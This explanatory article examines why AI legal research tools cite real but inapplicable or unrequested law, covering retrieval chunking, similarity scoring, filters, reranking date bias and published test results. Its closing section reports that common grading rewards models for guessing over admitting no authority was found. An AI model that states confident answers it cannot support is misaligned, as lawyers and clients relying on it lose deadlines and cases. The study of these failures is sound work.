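# Irrelevant and unrequested law in the answers of AI legal research tools

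## When a law applies to a question, and how AI research tools answer

AI legal research tools are programs that take a legal question in ordinary language and return a written answer with links to statutes, court rules and decided cases. Their use has spread from law firms to judges. Lebovits (2026), in *AI and the Courts*, cites a December 2025 Northwestern University survey of federal judges. More than 60% of the 112 judges who replied reported using at least one AI tool in their judicial work, most often for legal research.

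AI legal research tools are notorious for citing decisions that no court issued, but they can also mislead by citing real law. An answer may cite a statute from another state, cite a rule of criminal procedure in a dispute about an unpaid invoice, or give the right rule and then add several others that nobody asked for. The sources in such an answer are real, so a lawyer who checks only whether they exist will find nothing wrong.

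An authority is a legal source cited for a proposition, such as a statute, court rule, regulation or decided case. Governing authority determines the answer to the question asked, given the court, the date, the type of proceeding and the facts. Inapplicable authority is real authority that is used in an answer but does not govern the question. Unrequested authority is authority that the question did not call for, whether or not the answer describes it correctly. A single citation can be both inapplicable and unrequested. An accurate aside takes only a minute to read, but a client can lose the case if an inapplicable rule is used in place of the governing one.

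### What makes an authority govern a question

The first test is jurisdiction, meaning which legal system's law applies. In the United States, the federal government and each state have their own statutes, courts and court rules, and one lawsuit can involve the law of more than one of them. When a federal court hears a contract dispute between citizens of different states, it generally applies state law to the contract and federal rules to the procedure. A researcher therefore cannot tell which law governs a question just from knowing that the case is in federal court.

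For decided cases, the level of the court also matters. A decision is binding authority for a court that must follow it and persuasive authority for a court that may consider it but is free to disagree. The Supreme Court's decisions on federal law bind every court in the country. Decisions of a federal court of appeals bind the federal trial courts in its region, or circuit, and are only persuasive elsewhere. A federal trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges in later cases. On questions of state law, the decisions of the state's highest court are binding, even in federal court.

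Lawyers often cite persuasive authority, particularly where no binding decision exists, and an AI answer can reasonably do the same if it labels the authority as persuasive. The answer is flawed if it presents a persuasive decision as binding or omits the binding one. Lebovits, a New York judge, lists "jurisdictional slippage" among the faults to look for in AI-generated drafts. His examples are ignoring controlling decisions of the Appellate Division, New York's intermediate appeals court, and treating a federal or another state's standard of review as New York law.

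An authority must also be in force on the date that matters, which may be in the past. For example, the law of 2019 may govern an injury that happened that year. A case loses its force when a higher court overrules it, and the loss can be indirect. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested legal research tools in 2024 and describe an answer from Lexis+ AI that applied the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The answer linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned. The outdated law came from that case's description of *Casey*, so a lawyer who checked only whether *Reynolds* was still in force would have missed the problem.

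The type of proceeding (civil, criminal, administrative and so on) determines which procedural rules apply. In a civil case one party sues another, usually for money or a court order, while in a criminal case the government prosecutes. The federal courts keep separate rulebooks for civil, criminal, bankruptcy and appellate procedure, and the numbering overlaps, so "Rule 4" is ambiguous without the name of its rulebook. Rule 4 of the civil rules concerns the summons that starts a lawsuit, Rule 4 of the criminal rules concerns arrest warrants, and Rule 4 of the appellate rules sets the time for an appeal.

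Finally, a statute may set its own conditions for when it applies. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against employment discrimination, covers private employers with at least fifteen employees. It does not apply to a worker at a ten-person company, even though it is a current federal statute on the right subject. Magesh and colleagues make the general point that similar-sounding text from the correct time and place may still not apply if its special conditions are not met, and that a special rule may conflict with a broader one. Whether these conditions are met depends on facts that a typed question often leaves out.

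### From a typed question to a written answer

These tools usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches documents and a language model writes the answer from them. Before anyone asks a question, the provider's software typically cuts long documents into passages, called chunks, that it can index and retrieve separately. For each chunk, it computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar wording or meaning have embeddings that are close together.

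When a lawyer types a question, the system turns it into an embedding too and looks for the chunks whose embeddings are closest, often running a keyword search alongside. It then scores and filters the results to get a manageable set. The software puts those passages, the question and some standing instructions into the language model's prompt, and the model writes the answer. Finally, the software links the citations to the provider's database, sometimes after further automatic checks.

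Magesh and colleagues compare answering with a search step to taking an open-book exam. Without a search step, a model asked for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education* has to rely on what it learned in training, which may work for a famous case but fail for an obscure one. With a search step, the system looks up the case and gives the model the date.

Retrieval helps most where the question has one clear answer in one document. It helps less with deciding which law applies, because a database of genuine law also contains law that does not apply to the question. LexisNexis, one of the two dominant American legal publishers, promoted its tool as drawing on a "closed universe of authoritative content". That content includes the statutes of every other state as well as those of the state the lawyer needs. A working link to a real case also does not guarantee that the case answers the question.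 When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the tool returned a real decision from the Eastern District of Virginia, written by Judge Brinkema.

Newer tools search more than once. LexisNexis (2026), announcing its Austrian product in September, described an assistant that splits a complex task into sub-questions, assesses what it finds and adjusts its search accordingly. This gives the tool more than one chance to find the governing rule, and it also means the tool judges relevance several times before the lawyer sees any text.

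### The main products in late 2026

The two established publishers sell the tools that combine a language model with their own databases. LexisNexis offers Lexis+ with Protégé, the successor to Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis, *Lexis+ with Protégé*), which was the product in the 2024 tests. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sells Westlaw with CoCounsel and a broader assistant, CoCounsel Legal. It has also built its own language model, Thomson, for legal, tax and regulatory work (Thomson Reuters, 2026).

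Both companies expanded their products in October 2026. CoCounsel Legal now combines material from more than 100 countries and territories in one workflow, according to Neilson (2026), in *New CoCounsel capability puts global research into one place*. This is useful for cross-border work, but for a question about a single court it also adds law that does not govern. LexisNexis put its research, analytics and news services behind a single prompt box and introduced Shepard's Verify, an extension of its citator. (A citator shows whether a later court has overruled, reversed or otherwise affected an authority; Westlaw's is KeyCite.) According to the company's announcement, Legal Futures' *As lawyers face AI switching overload* (2026), Shepard's Verify helps lawyers to assess the status of a citation, the accuracy of quotations and whether the authority supports the proposition it is cited for.

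General AI companies entered the market the same year. Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, counts four launches in five months: Anthropic's Claude for Legal in May, Google's Gemini Enterprise for Legal in August, OpenAI's Astra for Law in September and Microsoft's Copilot for Legal in October. All four combine legal skills or agents with connectors to specialist products. Microsoft's legal research partners include Bloomberg Law and Descrybe, and its specialised legal AI partners include Harvey and Legora. One company may therefore supply the model and another the law, which makes it harder for a user to tell where an inapplicable citation came from. Ambrogi notes that Microsoft released no independent legal benchmark results with its launch.

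### One question and five errors

AI legal research tools can misuse real law in very different ways. Suppose a lawyer asks one of them, "How long does a private party have to appeal a final judgment in a federal civil case?"

The answer is in Rule 4 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. The Fourth Circuit's *Rule 4. Appeal as of Right* (2026) gives the text as of March 23, 2026. U.S. Courts' *Pending Rules and Forms Amendments* lists the changes due on December 1, 2026, and Rule 4 is not among them. The list does include an appellate "Form 4", an affidavit for people who cannot afford court fees. Part (a) of the rule covers civil cases and part (b) covers criminal ones.

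| Provision | Who may appeal | Period | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4(a)(1)(A) | A party in a civil case | 30 days | Entry of the judgment or order |
| 4(a)(1)(B) | Any party in a civil case that involves the United States, its agencies or certain of its officers | 60 days | Entry of the judgment or order |
| 4(a)(3) | Another party in a civil case, after someone else has appealed in time | 14 days, or that party's ordinary period if it ends later | Filing of the first notice of appeal |
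| 4(b)(1)(A) | A criminal defendant | 14 days | Entry of the judgment or order, or the government's notice of appeal, whichever is later |
| 4(b)(1)(B) | The government in a criminal case, where it may appeal | 30 days | Entry of the judgment or order, or a defendant's notice of appeal, whichever is later |

So the basic answer is 30 days. A careful answer would add that the period is 60 days if the opponent is the federal government, because "private party" describes only one side of the case. It would also warn that certain motions after judgment, such as a timely motion for a new trial, postpone the start of the period. The lawyer did not mention either point, but both can change the deadline. A reader can't verify an answer from the number and the rule's name alone, since 14 and 30 days appear in both parts of the rule.

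The first example is an answer that gives 30 days under Rule 4(a) and continues, "In a criminal case, by contrast, a defendant has 14 days under Rule 4(b)." The whole answer is true, and the label "in a criminal case" makes clear that the second sentence concerns another type of proceeding. This is the mildest form of unrequested authority. It takes the lawyer some time to read, and perhaps a click to confirm. Ten such additions, however, could make it hard to find the one deadline the lawyer needs.

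The same material is harder to use without the label, as in "The time to appeal is 30 days under Rule 4(a) and 14 days under Rule 4(b)." An appellate specialist will immediately disregard the second half. A newcomer, or someone without a lawyer, may not know that Rule 4(a) covers civil cases and Rule 4(b) covers criminal ones. They may treat 14 days as the safe choice and rush a decision they had 30 days to make. They may also confuse it with the 14-day civil period in Rule 4(a)(3).

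If the tool answers "14 days" and cites Rule 4(b)(1)(A), it has replaced the governing rule with one that doesn't apply. A lawyer who believes it and files on day 12 loses only time to prepare. But a client who first calls on day 20 will hear that the chance to appeal has gone, although ten days remain. The error can also hurt the winning side, whose lawyer may declare the dispute over on day 15 and then receive a notice of appeal on day 28. An automatic check of whether the source supports the sentence might miss this error, because Rule 4(b) does set a 14-day period and the check doesn't test whether the sentence answers the question.

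A rule from another jurisdiction can do worse harm, because it may state a longer deadline. North Dakota has its own appellate Rule 4, with a nearly identical title. The version in North Dakota Courts' *Rule 4. Appeal*, in effect from August 2001 to March 2003, gave civil parties 60 days from service of notice that the judgment had been entered. For the federal question, that version is both out of date and from the wrong jurisdiction. A lawyer who followed it and filed on day 45 would miss the federal deadline by 15 days. Federal Rule 4(a)(5) allows an extension, but the party must ask the trial court for it within 30 days after the original period expires, which is ordinarily by day 60. The party must also show good cause or excusable neglect, and the Supreme Court observed in *Pioneer Investment Services v. Brunswick Associates* (1993) that ignorance of the rules does not usually count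 as excusable. A lawyer who files on day 59 and discovers the error on day 61 is too late to request the extension.

Courts enforce this deadline strictly. Congress has written the ordinary civil period into a statute, and in *Bowles v. Russell* (2007) the Supreme Court treated the statutory limits on civil appeals as limits on a court's power to hear the case. The trial judge had given a prisoner 17 days to file, although the law allowed only 14. The prisoner filed after the 14 days but within the 17, and he lost his appeal. A research tool's mistake is unlikely to excuse a late notice, since even a federal judge's mistake does not.

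In the remaining error, the tool correctly answers "30 days" and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A), but adds *United States v. Robinson* (1960) as a supporting case. *Robinson* is a real Supreme Court decision about late notices of appeal, but the appellants were criminal defendants and the case did not set the deadline for civil appeals. Magesh and colleagues would class such a citation as misgrounded. The client is safe because the deadline is right, but the lawyer may spend time reading a case that does not help, or may copy it into a brief and have to explain it to a judge.

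Yet *Robinson*, a criminal case, would be a sensible citation for a different statement, that a timely notice of appeal is "mandatory and jurisdictional". The committee that drafted the federal appellate rules cited it for that point in a 1967 note, which appears in Justia's *Rules of Appellate Procedure*, and applied the point to both civil and criminal appeals. *Bowles* later confirmed that the civil deadline is jurisdictional, but courts of appeals no longer treat a criminal defendant's deadline that way, because it comes from a court rule and not from a statute.

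Existing labels for AI errors cover little of this. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Lexis plans to mark suspect citations in court opinions as a fictional citation, a fictional case name attached to a real citation, a fictional quotation or a fictional holding. The *Robinson* citation comes close to a fictional holding if the answer implies that the case decided the civil period. The other four errors involve real rules, which the answer may quote perfectly.

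### When criminal law belongs in a civil answer

Telling the tool to leave criminal law out of civil answers would remove Rule 4(b) from the example, but it would also remove law that some civil questions require.

The privilege against self-incrimination, for example, applies in civil suits, though a reader could easily conclude otherwise from the Fifth Amendment, which provides that nobody must be a witness against himself "in any criminal case". The Supreme Court held in *McCarthy v. Arndstein* (1924) that a witness in a civil proceeding may refuse to give answers that could expose him to prosecution. In *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), however, the Court recognised that the Constitution does not forbid drawing an unfavourable conclusion from a party's silence in a civil action. A lawyer whose client faces a fraud suit and a criminal investigation at the same time needs to know both points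 before the client testifies.

Civil racketeering claims depend on criminal law even more directly. The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) lets people sue for three times their losses when a pattern of racketeering has injured their business or property. The statute defines racketeering by a list of crimes, including mail fraud and wire fraud, so the person suing has to prove the elements of those crimes in civil court. No earlier conviction is necessary in most cases, as the Supreme Court decided in *Sedima v. Imrex* (1985). RICO is in Title 18 of the United States Code, the federal criminal code, so a filter that excluded Title 18 from civil research would also exclude the provision that creates the civil claim.

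In an ordinary accident case, a criminal statute can affect civil liability through the law of negligence. Many states treat the breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself, even if the statute's only stated penalty is a fine or jail. New York's highest court took this approach in *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), which concerned a buggy travelling after dark without the lights that a highway statute required. The statute must generally aim to protect people like the injured person from the kind of harm that occurred, and in some states a breach is only evidence of negligence. The same traffic offence may therefore be central to one collision case and irrelevant to another, although its text and "criminal" label are the same in both.

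To judge whether a source is relevant, a researcher has to look past its label and know what proposition it supports and whether the answer depends on that proposition. For example, a writ of *coram nobis* is a means of attacking an old criminal conviction, usually after the sentence is over, so the judgment, parties and facts all look criminal. But Rule 4(a)(1)(C) treats an appeal from an order granting or denying the writ as a civil appeal, and because the United States is a party, the period is 60 days. A tool that went by the subject matter would answer 14 days, which is the period for a criminal defendant's appeal.

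## How the search step brings in law that does not apply

Search software also selects passages largely by wording and subject matter. But whether a passage governs a question often depends on facts outside it, such as the heading above it, the code it belongs to or the years it was in force. A typical search can lose this information at several stages before the language model writes anything.

### Cutting texts into chunks

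Providers split long documents into passages because an embedding captures a short passage better than a whole legal code, and because a prompt has room for only a small part of the database. Simple software splits the text after a fixed number of characters, while better software looks for paragraph breaks. Either method can separate a passage from the heading that shows when it applies.

This can happen to the federal rule on appeal deadlines. Rule 4(b)(1)(B) gives the government 30 days to appeal in a criminal case, but its text doesn't include the word "criminal". It begins "When the government is entitled to appeal", and the heading of part (b) and the paragraph before it show that it concerns criminal cases. On its own, it looks like a 30-day deadline for any government appeal, although the government has 60 days in a civil case.

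Splitting a law into pieces for search can also separate a provision from its rule. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) gives an example from Article 150 of the Brazilian constitution. One sub-item only lists religious entities, temples and their charitable organisations. The rule that governments may not tax them is in the article's opening words and the item above the list, so a search that returns only the sub-item leaves out the rule.

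Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, measured how often a search picks the wrong document. They cut contracts and privacy policies into 500-character chunks and asked questions about particular documents. In a pool of 362 non-disclosure agreements, more than 95% of the retrieved chunks came from the wrong agreement. One question named the company Evelozcity, but the search returned the title of another company's agreement. The clause that answered the question referred only to "the Recipient", so nothing in it identified Evelozcity.

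The 95% figure doesn't apply to legal research, because non-disclosure agreements are unusually alike and the study did not test statutes or cases. The cause may well apply, though, since a chunk from the middle of the federal Rule 4 or North Dakota's own Rule 4 may contain nothing to show which court system it belongs to.

As a remedy, Reuter and colleagues had a language model write a summary of about 150 characters for each document, which the software put at the start of every chunk from that document. This roughly halved the share of retrieved chunks that came from the wrong document. Two legal experts then helped design summaries to highlight the differences between similar contracts, but these did no better overall than the generic ones. For Evelozcity, the expert-guided summaries led the search to the right agreement, but to its introductory boilerplate.

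For a court rule, the provider could skip the summary and begin each chunk with the document's own headings, for example "Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, Rule 4(b), Appeal in a Criminal Case".

### Scoring passages by similarity

Once the software has an embedding for the question and one for each chunk, it needs a way to compare them. A common choice is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers:

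similarity(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (√(q₁² + … + qₙ²) × √(d₁² + … + dₙ²))

Here *q* is the embedding of the question, *d* is the embedding of a passage and *n* is the number of values in each. The score is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Dates, courts and types of proceeding affect the score only to the extent that the embeddings encode them.

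An invented example shows how easily other features can outweigh the type of proceeding. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which don't correspond neatly to legal concepts, but suppose there were only four. The first measures how much a text is about appeals, and the second how much it is about deadlines. The third is positive for civil cases and negative for criminal ones, and the fourth measures how much the text is about the government. The question about a private party's civil appeal gets the numbers 5, 5, 1 and 0.

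| Passage (all numbers invented) | Appeals | Deadlines | Civil (+) or criminal (−) | Government | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4(a)(1)(A): 30 days, civil case | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.996 |
| 4(b)(1)(A): 14 days, defendant in a criminal case | 5 | 6 | −1 | 0 | 0.960 |
| 4(b)(1)(B): 30 days, government in a criminal case | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0.953 |
| 4(a)(1)(B): 60 days, civil case involving the United States | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0.835 |

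The first two passages are opposites on the one point that decides which of them governs, but their scores differ by less than 0.04 because they match on everything else. The third passage scores zero for type of proceeding because its text mentions neither type.

The software then keeps the highest-scoring passages, up to a fixed number called *k*. If *k* is three, the model receives one civil paragraph and two criminal ones. The 60-day period ranks fourth, so it is left out. An inapplicable passage can therefore do harm even if the model ignores it, by taking the place of one that applies. Raising *k* to four would include the 60-day period, but in a database of millions of passages a higher *k* also adds more related passages that do not apply. Unless the designer sets a minimum score, the search returns *k* passages even when nothing in the database answers the question.

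Keyword search can help when a single word separates two rules, as "civil" separates the first two passages in the table. It does not help with a paragraph that contains neither "civil" nor "criminal". When Reuter and colleagues added keyword search to their system, the system found the right document more often but was worse at finding the right text.

### Reranking and filtering

Many systems rerank the results with a second, slower model that processes the question together with each passage. This model is more likely to detect that the question is about a civil case and the passage is about a criminal one. However, it can reorder only what the first search found, and it usually works only from the question and the words in the chunk.

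Reranking can also introduce a bias toward newer text. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fang and colleagues attached made-up publication dates to passages without changing their content. Language models used as rerankers moved the passages with newer dates up. This bias is a problem in law, where an old statute may be the one that governs.

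A filter uses labels, or metadata, to exclude passages from the wrong jurisdiction, court, period or type of proceeding. Unlike a similarity score, it gives a yes or no for each passage, but it is only as precise as the labels. If a provider labels the whole of Rule 4 as one document, an accurate label is "civil and criminal". A search restricted to civil law will include the entire rule, and the criminal paragraphs will stay in the top three results. If the provider allows only one label and chooses "criminal", the same search will exclude the entire rule, including the passage with the right answer.

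If each paragraph has its own label, the filter removes both criminal paragraphs from the table, and the 60-day period moves up to second place. Some paragraphs still need more than one label. Rule 4(c), for example, sets when a prisoner's notice of appeal counts as filed in both civil and criminal cases.

### Retrieval failures in the 2024 tools

Magesh and colleagues traced several errors in commercial products to the search step. They asked Lexis+ AI to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns jury instructions about a criminal defendant's mistake of fact. The tool relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude". The two terms sound related but have unrelated legal meanings.

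A bar exam question described a plane crash and asked whether the court should grant the airline's motion to dismiss a wrongful death suit. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product that searched the company's own practice guides, retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent litigation. The question included the words "motion to dismiss", but the answer depended on negligence law. A lawyer would have identified that issue before searching, and Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool did not.

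Another question concerned deadlines under Bankruptcy Rule 4004, which limits the time for objecting to the discharge of a person's debts. Lexis+ AI cited and described a case about the tax code's deadline for going to the Tax Court. Both are federal filing deadlines, so a passage about one can closely resemble a passage about the other.

The vendors' systems are closed, so these causes are inferences. The products listed the documents they retrieved but did not show which passages reached the model. In the bankruptcy example, the excerpt may have lacked the words identifying it as tax law, or the model may have received those words and ignored them. The queries are good evidence of how a search can go wrong, but they date from March to May 2024, so they are a poor guide to how often current products make such errors.

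A filter can also run too late. Westlaw's 2024 tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues think the software may have written the statement first, added citations afterwards and suppressed any case with a red flag in KeyCite. If they are right, the filter removed the citation that would have alerted the lawyer but left the outdated law in the answer.

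### Can a similarity score capture legal validity?

Better embeddings might separate "moral wrong" from "moral turpitude", but de Martim argues that no embedding can guarantee that the closest passage is valid. Legal correctness depends on whether a norm was in force on the relevant date, where it stands in the structure of the law and which official act gave it force. A similarity score measures only how close two texts are. De Martim concludes that legal tools need a database that records the structure, the dated versions and the official acts directly. A language model would query it through fixed operations, such as retrieving the version of an article in force on a given day.

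The paper contains no benchmark of its own. Experiments by other researchers give some idea of how far the argument holds.

The argument is strongest for law that has changed over time. On July 1, 2024, India replaced its Code of Criminal Procedure of 1973 with a new code, the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita. Much of the substance carried over under new section numbers. Bail for a person who expects to be arrested moved from section 438 to section 482. In the old code, section 482 preserved the inherent powers of the High Courts, which lawyers invoked to have prosecutions quashed. A similarity search for this kind of bail will rate the old and new provisions as almost equally similar to the query, and a keyword search for "section 482" will return two unrelated provisions. Neither search can settle which code governs, because the old code still applies to appeals, trials and investigations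 that were pending when the new one took effect.

*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) tested the same problem on French tax law. The standard corporate tax rate in article 219 of the tax code fell in steps from 33⅓% in 2018 to 25% in 2022, while the article kept its number. Successive versions of such an article are nearly identical, so their embeddings are closer to one another than to those of any other text. The researchers put 209 questions about less familiar figures to eleven language models. When the models were given the current version of the correct article, they gave the right article and figure for an average of 2.7% of the questions, about the same as when they answered from memory. With a search over dated versions, they reached 98.3%.

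The 2.7% is low by design, because the researchers chose questions that no model could answer from memory, and for all but one of them the figure had disappeared from the current text. The 98.3% is more useful for judging remedies, and it partly contradicts de Martim. The successful system had no database of official acts. It found articles with ordinary embeddings and keywords, then replaced each one with the version in force on the date in the question. The questions gave it some help, since 84% of them contained the article number.

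A Thai study gives a better idea of how much using the wrong version of a law matters in ordinary disputes. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, checked 156,650 court decisions and found that about half cite a provision that the legislature has since amended or repealed. They then had 13 models answer questions from real cases, with either the law in force at the time or today's text. Using today's version of an amended provision lowered the score by 0.25 points out of ten. The drop was 0.79 points where the provision had been repealed and the current code had no replacement. Amendments that changed only the wording had no effect, while those that changed the rule lowered the score by 0.45 points. Outdated law is common, but it changes the answer much less often than one might expect from the French figures.

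The evidence on legal structure is more mixed. Reuter and colleagues confirmed that chunks lose their context, but their remedy kept the similarity search and added the missing context to the text. Prior and colleagues compared an embedding search with a method in which the model picked provisions from a statute's table of contents. The second method uses the statute's structure, yet the two did about equally well on questions about recent amendments. Similarity search still cannot guarantee completeness. A database that records which paragraphs belong to Rule 4(a) can list every exception in it, whereas a top-*k* search may miss one, as in the invented example.

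The third part of the argument is that official acts can change the law without changing its text. The presumption of innocence in the Brazilian constitution has had the same wording since 1988. In 1991, the Federal Supreme Court allowed a convicted defendant to be imprisoned before the last appeal was over. It forbade this in 2009, allowed it again in 2016 and forbade it again in 2019. A filter on the date of the text would return the same words for each of those years and miss all four decisions.

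American citators already record much of this history for cases, so Westlaw and Lexis can draw on more than similarity. But citators mostly flag whole cases, and the overruled law in the Lexis+ AI answer on abortion came from a case that had not itself been overruled.

The argument therefore holds for the similarity score, which depends only on two texts, but not for every tool that uses such a score, because a filter or a table of dated versions can supply some of the missing information. According to the paper, some systems do go beyond the standard design. Its own proposal is also expensive, by its own account, because legal experts would have to build the database and update it after every amendment and ruling.

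### Identifying the issue before searching

With the plane crash, the tool needed to recognise a negligence question, and dated versions would not have helped it do that. Some systems therefore have a model identify the relevant area of law before they search.

Prior and colleagues built a system of this kind for German statutes. Software extracts the date of the facts from the question, and a model identifies the statute that applies. The search then considers only provisions of that statute in force on that date and passes the six closest matches to the model. One test question describes a police officer who ordered a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017, although a judge was available to decide. This was unlawful at the time. A change in August 2017 made such orders lawful, so a tool that reads the current code will get the answer wrong.

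On 113 questions governed by an older version of a provision, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome 79% of the time with this system, 64% with web search and 35% from memory. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.2 reached it 73% of the time with the system, 47% with web search and 50% from memory, so web search did not improve its results. Web search also did markedly worse on facts from before late 2014 than on later ones, which is consistent with it favouring current law.

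When the researchers removed the date filter for some of the questions, accuracy fell substantially. They did not report a similar test for the step that names the statute, so there is firmer evidence for filtering by date than for identifying the issue first. Their method also needs a date in the question, and lawyers often leave one out. On questions that involved several provisions, ChatGPT-5.2 declined to answer 20 times out of 84 when it used the embedding search, compared with three times when it answered from memory. Six passages may have been too few for those questions.

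### Agents that search repeatedly

An agent can check its first results and search again if they concern the wrong area of law, such as bankruptcy, but it may repeat the same mistake. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that search agents seldom included a date in their queries, even when the date determined which version of a statute applied.

They trained a small model to do so and gave it a search tool with 16 major Chinese statutes in all their historical versions. Each article had a label showing when it was in force. The tool first removes articles from the wrong period, then combines three rankings that ignore the date, based on exact keywords, embeddings and a standard formula for word frequency. The agent's score for consistency with the date of the case was 58% to 80% higher than those of the systems it was compared with. This gain reflects both the training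 and the dated statutes.

A search tool does not help every model. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues let 33 models search the Thai law in force at the time of each case, 27 did better than they did from memory and six did worse. Each search returns its own top results, so repeated searching can also bring in more passages that do not apply.

De Martim points out that an agent with reliable tools can still leave a step out of its plan. It may retrieve the correct version of a statute but never check whether a later decision changed its meaning, and the answer will look as complete as if it had checked.

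### How strict filters lose governing law

A strict filter removes governing law whenever a label is wrong or the tool misclassifies the question. This is likely to happen with an appeal about *coram nobis*. If the tool classifies the question as criminal and searches only criminal provisions, it will miss Rule 4(a)(1)(C), which treats the appeal as civil. Similarly, in a contract dispute in federal court, a filter for federal law excludes the state law that governs the contract.

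A filter that admits only law in force today would stop a tool from citing repealed statutes in most current matters, but it would also remove India's old procedure code from questions about trials that were pending when the new code took effect. The Thai results show the harm in excluding old law, since models lost the most points where the governing provision was no longer in the current text.

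Filtering by the date of the facts is safer, but one date may not be enough. India replaced its penal code on the same day as its procedure code. Suppose someone committed an offence in June 2024 and the police registered the case in August. The Allahabad High Court held in *Deepu v. State of U.P.* (2024) that the old penal code defines the offence in such a case, while the new procedure code governs the investigation. A filter set to June would exclude the new procedure code, and one set to August would exclude the old penal code.

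These losses are harder to detect than the errors the filters prevent. A lawyer can see an inapplicable rule in an answer and reject it, but has no way to notice a governing rule that the software removed before the model started writing.

Designers can make filters less drastic. Cymbler and colleagues searched for the article first and chose the version afterwards, so a wrong date could produce the wrong version but not remove the article from the results. The correct version was among the top five results for 99% of their questions. A tool can also keep doubtful passages and label them "criminal cases only" or "repealed in 2024", but the model then has to take the labels into account.

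## Why the model uses inapplicable law and adds law nobody asked for

After the search, the language model has to write an answer from a handful of passages, some of which may not govern the question. It may rely on an inapplicable passage even when a heading or label shows that it does not apply. It may also find the governing rule and then add others that the lawyer did not ask for. Some of this comes from how the model processes the passages, and some from how developers train and grade it.

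### From passages to sentences

The model writes the answer one word or part of a word at a time, calculating which continuations are likely given the whole prompt and the text so far. Current models often write out some reasoning first, which may cover whether a rule applies. But nothing removes an inapplicable passage at this stage unless the designer adds a separate check.

In the earlier example about appeal deadlines, the model received one passage about civil cases and two about criminal ones. All three appear to say how long a party has to appeal. The model can reject the defendant's 14-day period because that passage mentions criminal cases, but the government's 30-day period is harder to reject because that passage is missing its heading.

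A model can also misread a passage that contains all the necessary information. Magesh and colleagues found several such errors in 2024. Westlaw's tool stated that a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in the virtual world Second Life, but the cited passage described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on unauthorised camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, without mentioning that the Missouri Supreme Court had struck down the ban in that case.

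A model can easily pick up inapplicable law from a court opinion, because opinions contain many statements of law that the court did not adopt. Before a court reaches its holding, meaning its decision on a legal question, it usually sets out the facts, both sides' arguments and the older rules.

### What the model learned in training

A model also draws on what it memorised in training. *Caveat Lector* (Mik, 2024) calls this parametric knowledge, after the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge can conflict with the retrieved text. Magesh and colleagues point out that the training data may contain far more text about a general rule than about a special rule that overrides it. The model may then follow the general rule even if the search found the special one. For example, it might answer "30 days" in a suit against a federal agency even though the 60-day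 provision is in the prompt.

One answer from the 2024 tests fits this explanation. Ask Practical Law AI stated that the "undue burden" test still applied to abortion regulations and cited three of the publisher's own articles. All three discussed the end of that test, and one had the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title. The model may have relied more on three decades of older text applying the test than on the articles. The excerpts it received may also have left out the change.

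More recent evidence suggests that models mostly rely on the text they are given when that text is sufficient. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested ten models on matching cited cases to their holdings. When Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash saw only a case's citation, it picked the right holding out of five 74% of the time, so it had memorised a lot of case law. When it also saw the surrounding passage, it reached 89%. Replacing the real case names and citations in the passages with fictitious ones lowered Gemini's accuracy by only about three points. However, the passages did not contradict what the models had learned, so the experiment does not show whether models would follow the text or their prior knowledge if the two conflicted. Demir also cites earlier work on checking citations in which a model's prior knowledge sometimes overrode the text it received.

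### Citations added after the sentence

Some systems may write a statement first and then search for a source to cite. This could easily produce inapplicable citations, because the search looks for text that resembles the statement. Suppose the model writes from memory that a party has 30 days to appeal, which is right for an ordinary civil case. The search could return Rule 4(b)(1)(B), which also sets a 30-day deadline but would not apply, because it covers appeals by the government in criminal cases.

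The evidence that a commercial product worked this way is indirect and comes from outdated rules that Westlaw's 2024 tool stated without naming the cases behind them. One question concerned the equity clean-up doctrine, which lets a court hearing a claim for a remedy such as an injunction also decide related claims for money. The tool stated the general rule correctly, then added an exception without a citation. The exception's wording appeared only in a Missouri case listed in the search results below the answer, and the state's supreme court had overruled that case on that point.

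This fits Magesh and colleagues' suspicion that the tool added citations in a second pass and suppressed cases with a red flag. But the model may have just left out the citation, and Thomson Reuters had published too little about the system to show which explanation is right.

If the tool did suppress flagged cases, it would have been safer to remove the statement along with the citation. But that could have removed good law, because a red flag may concern a different point in the case. Showing the case with its flag would let the lawyer decide.

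### Why guessing pays

If none of the passages answers the question, the tool should say that it found no authority that does. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but cannot lower it. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers who optimise their models for such tests may therefore be training them to guess.

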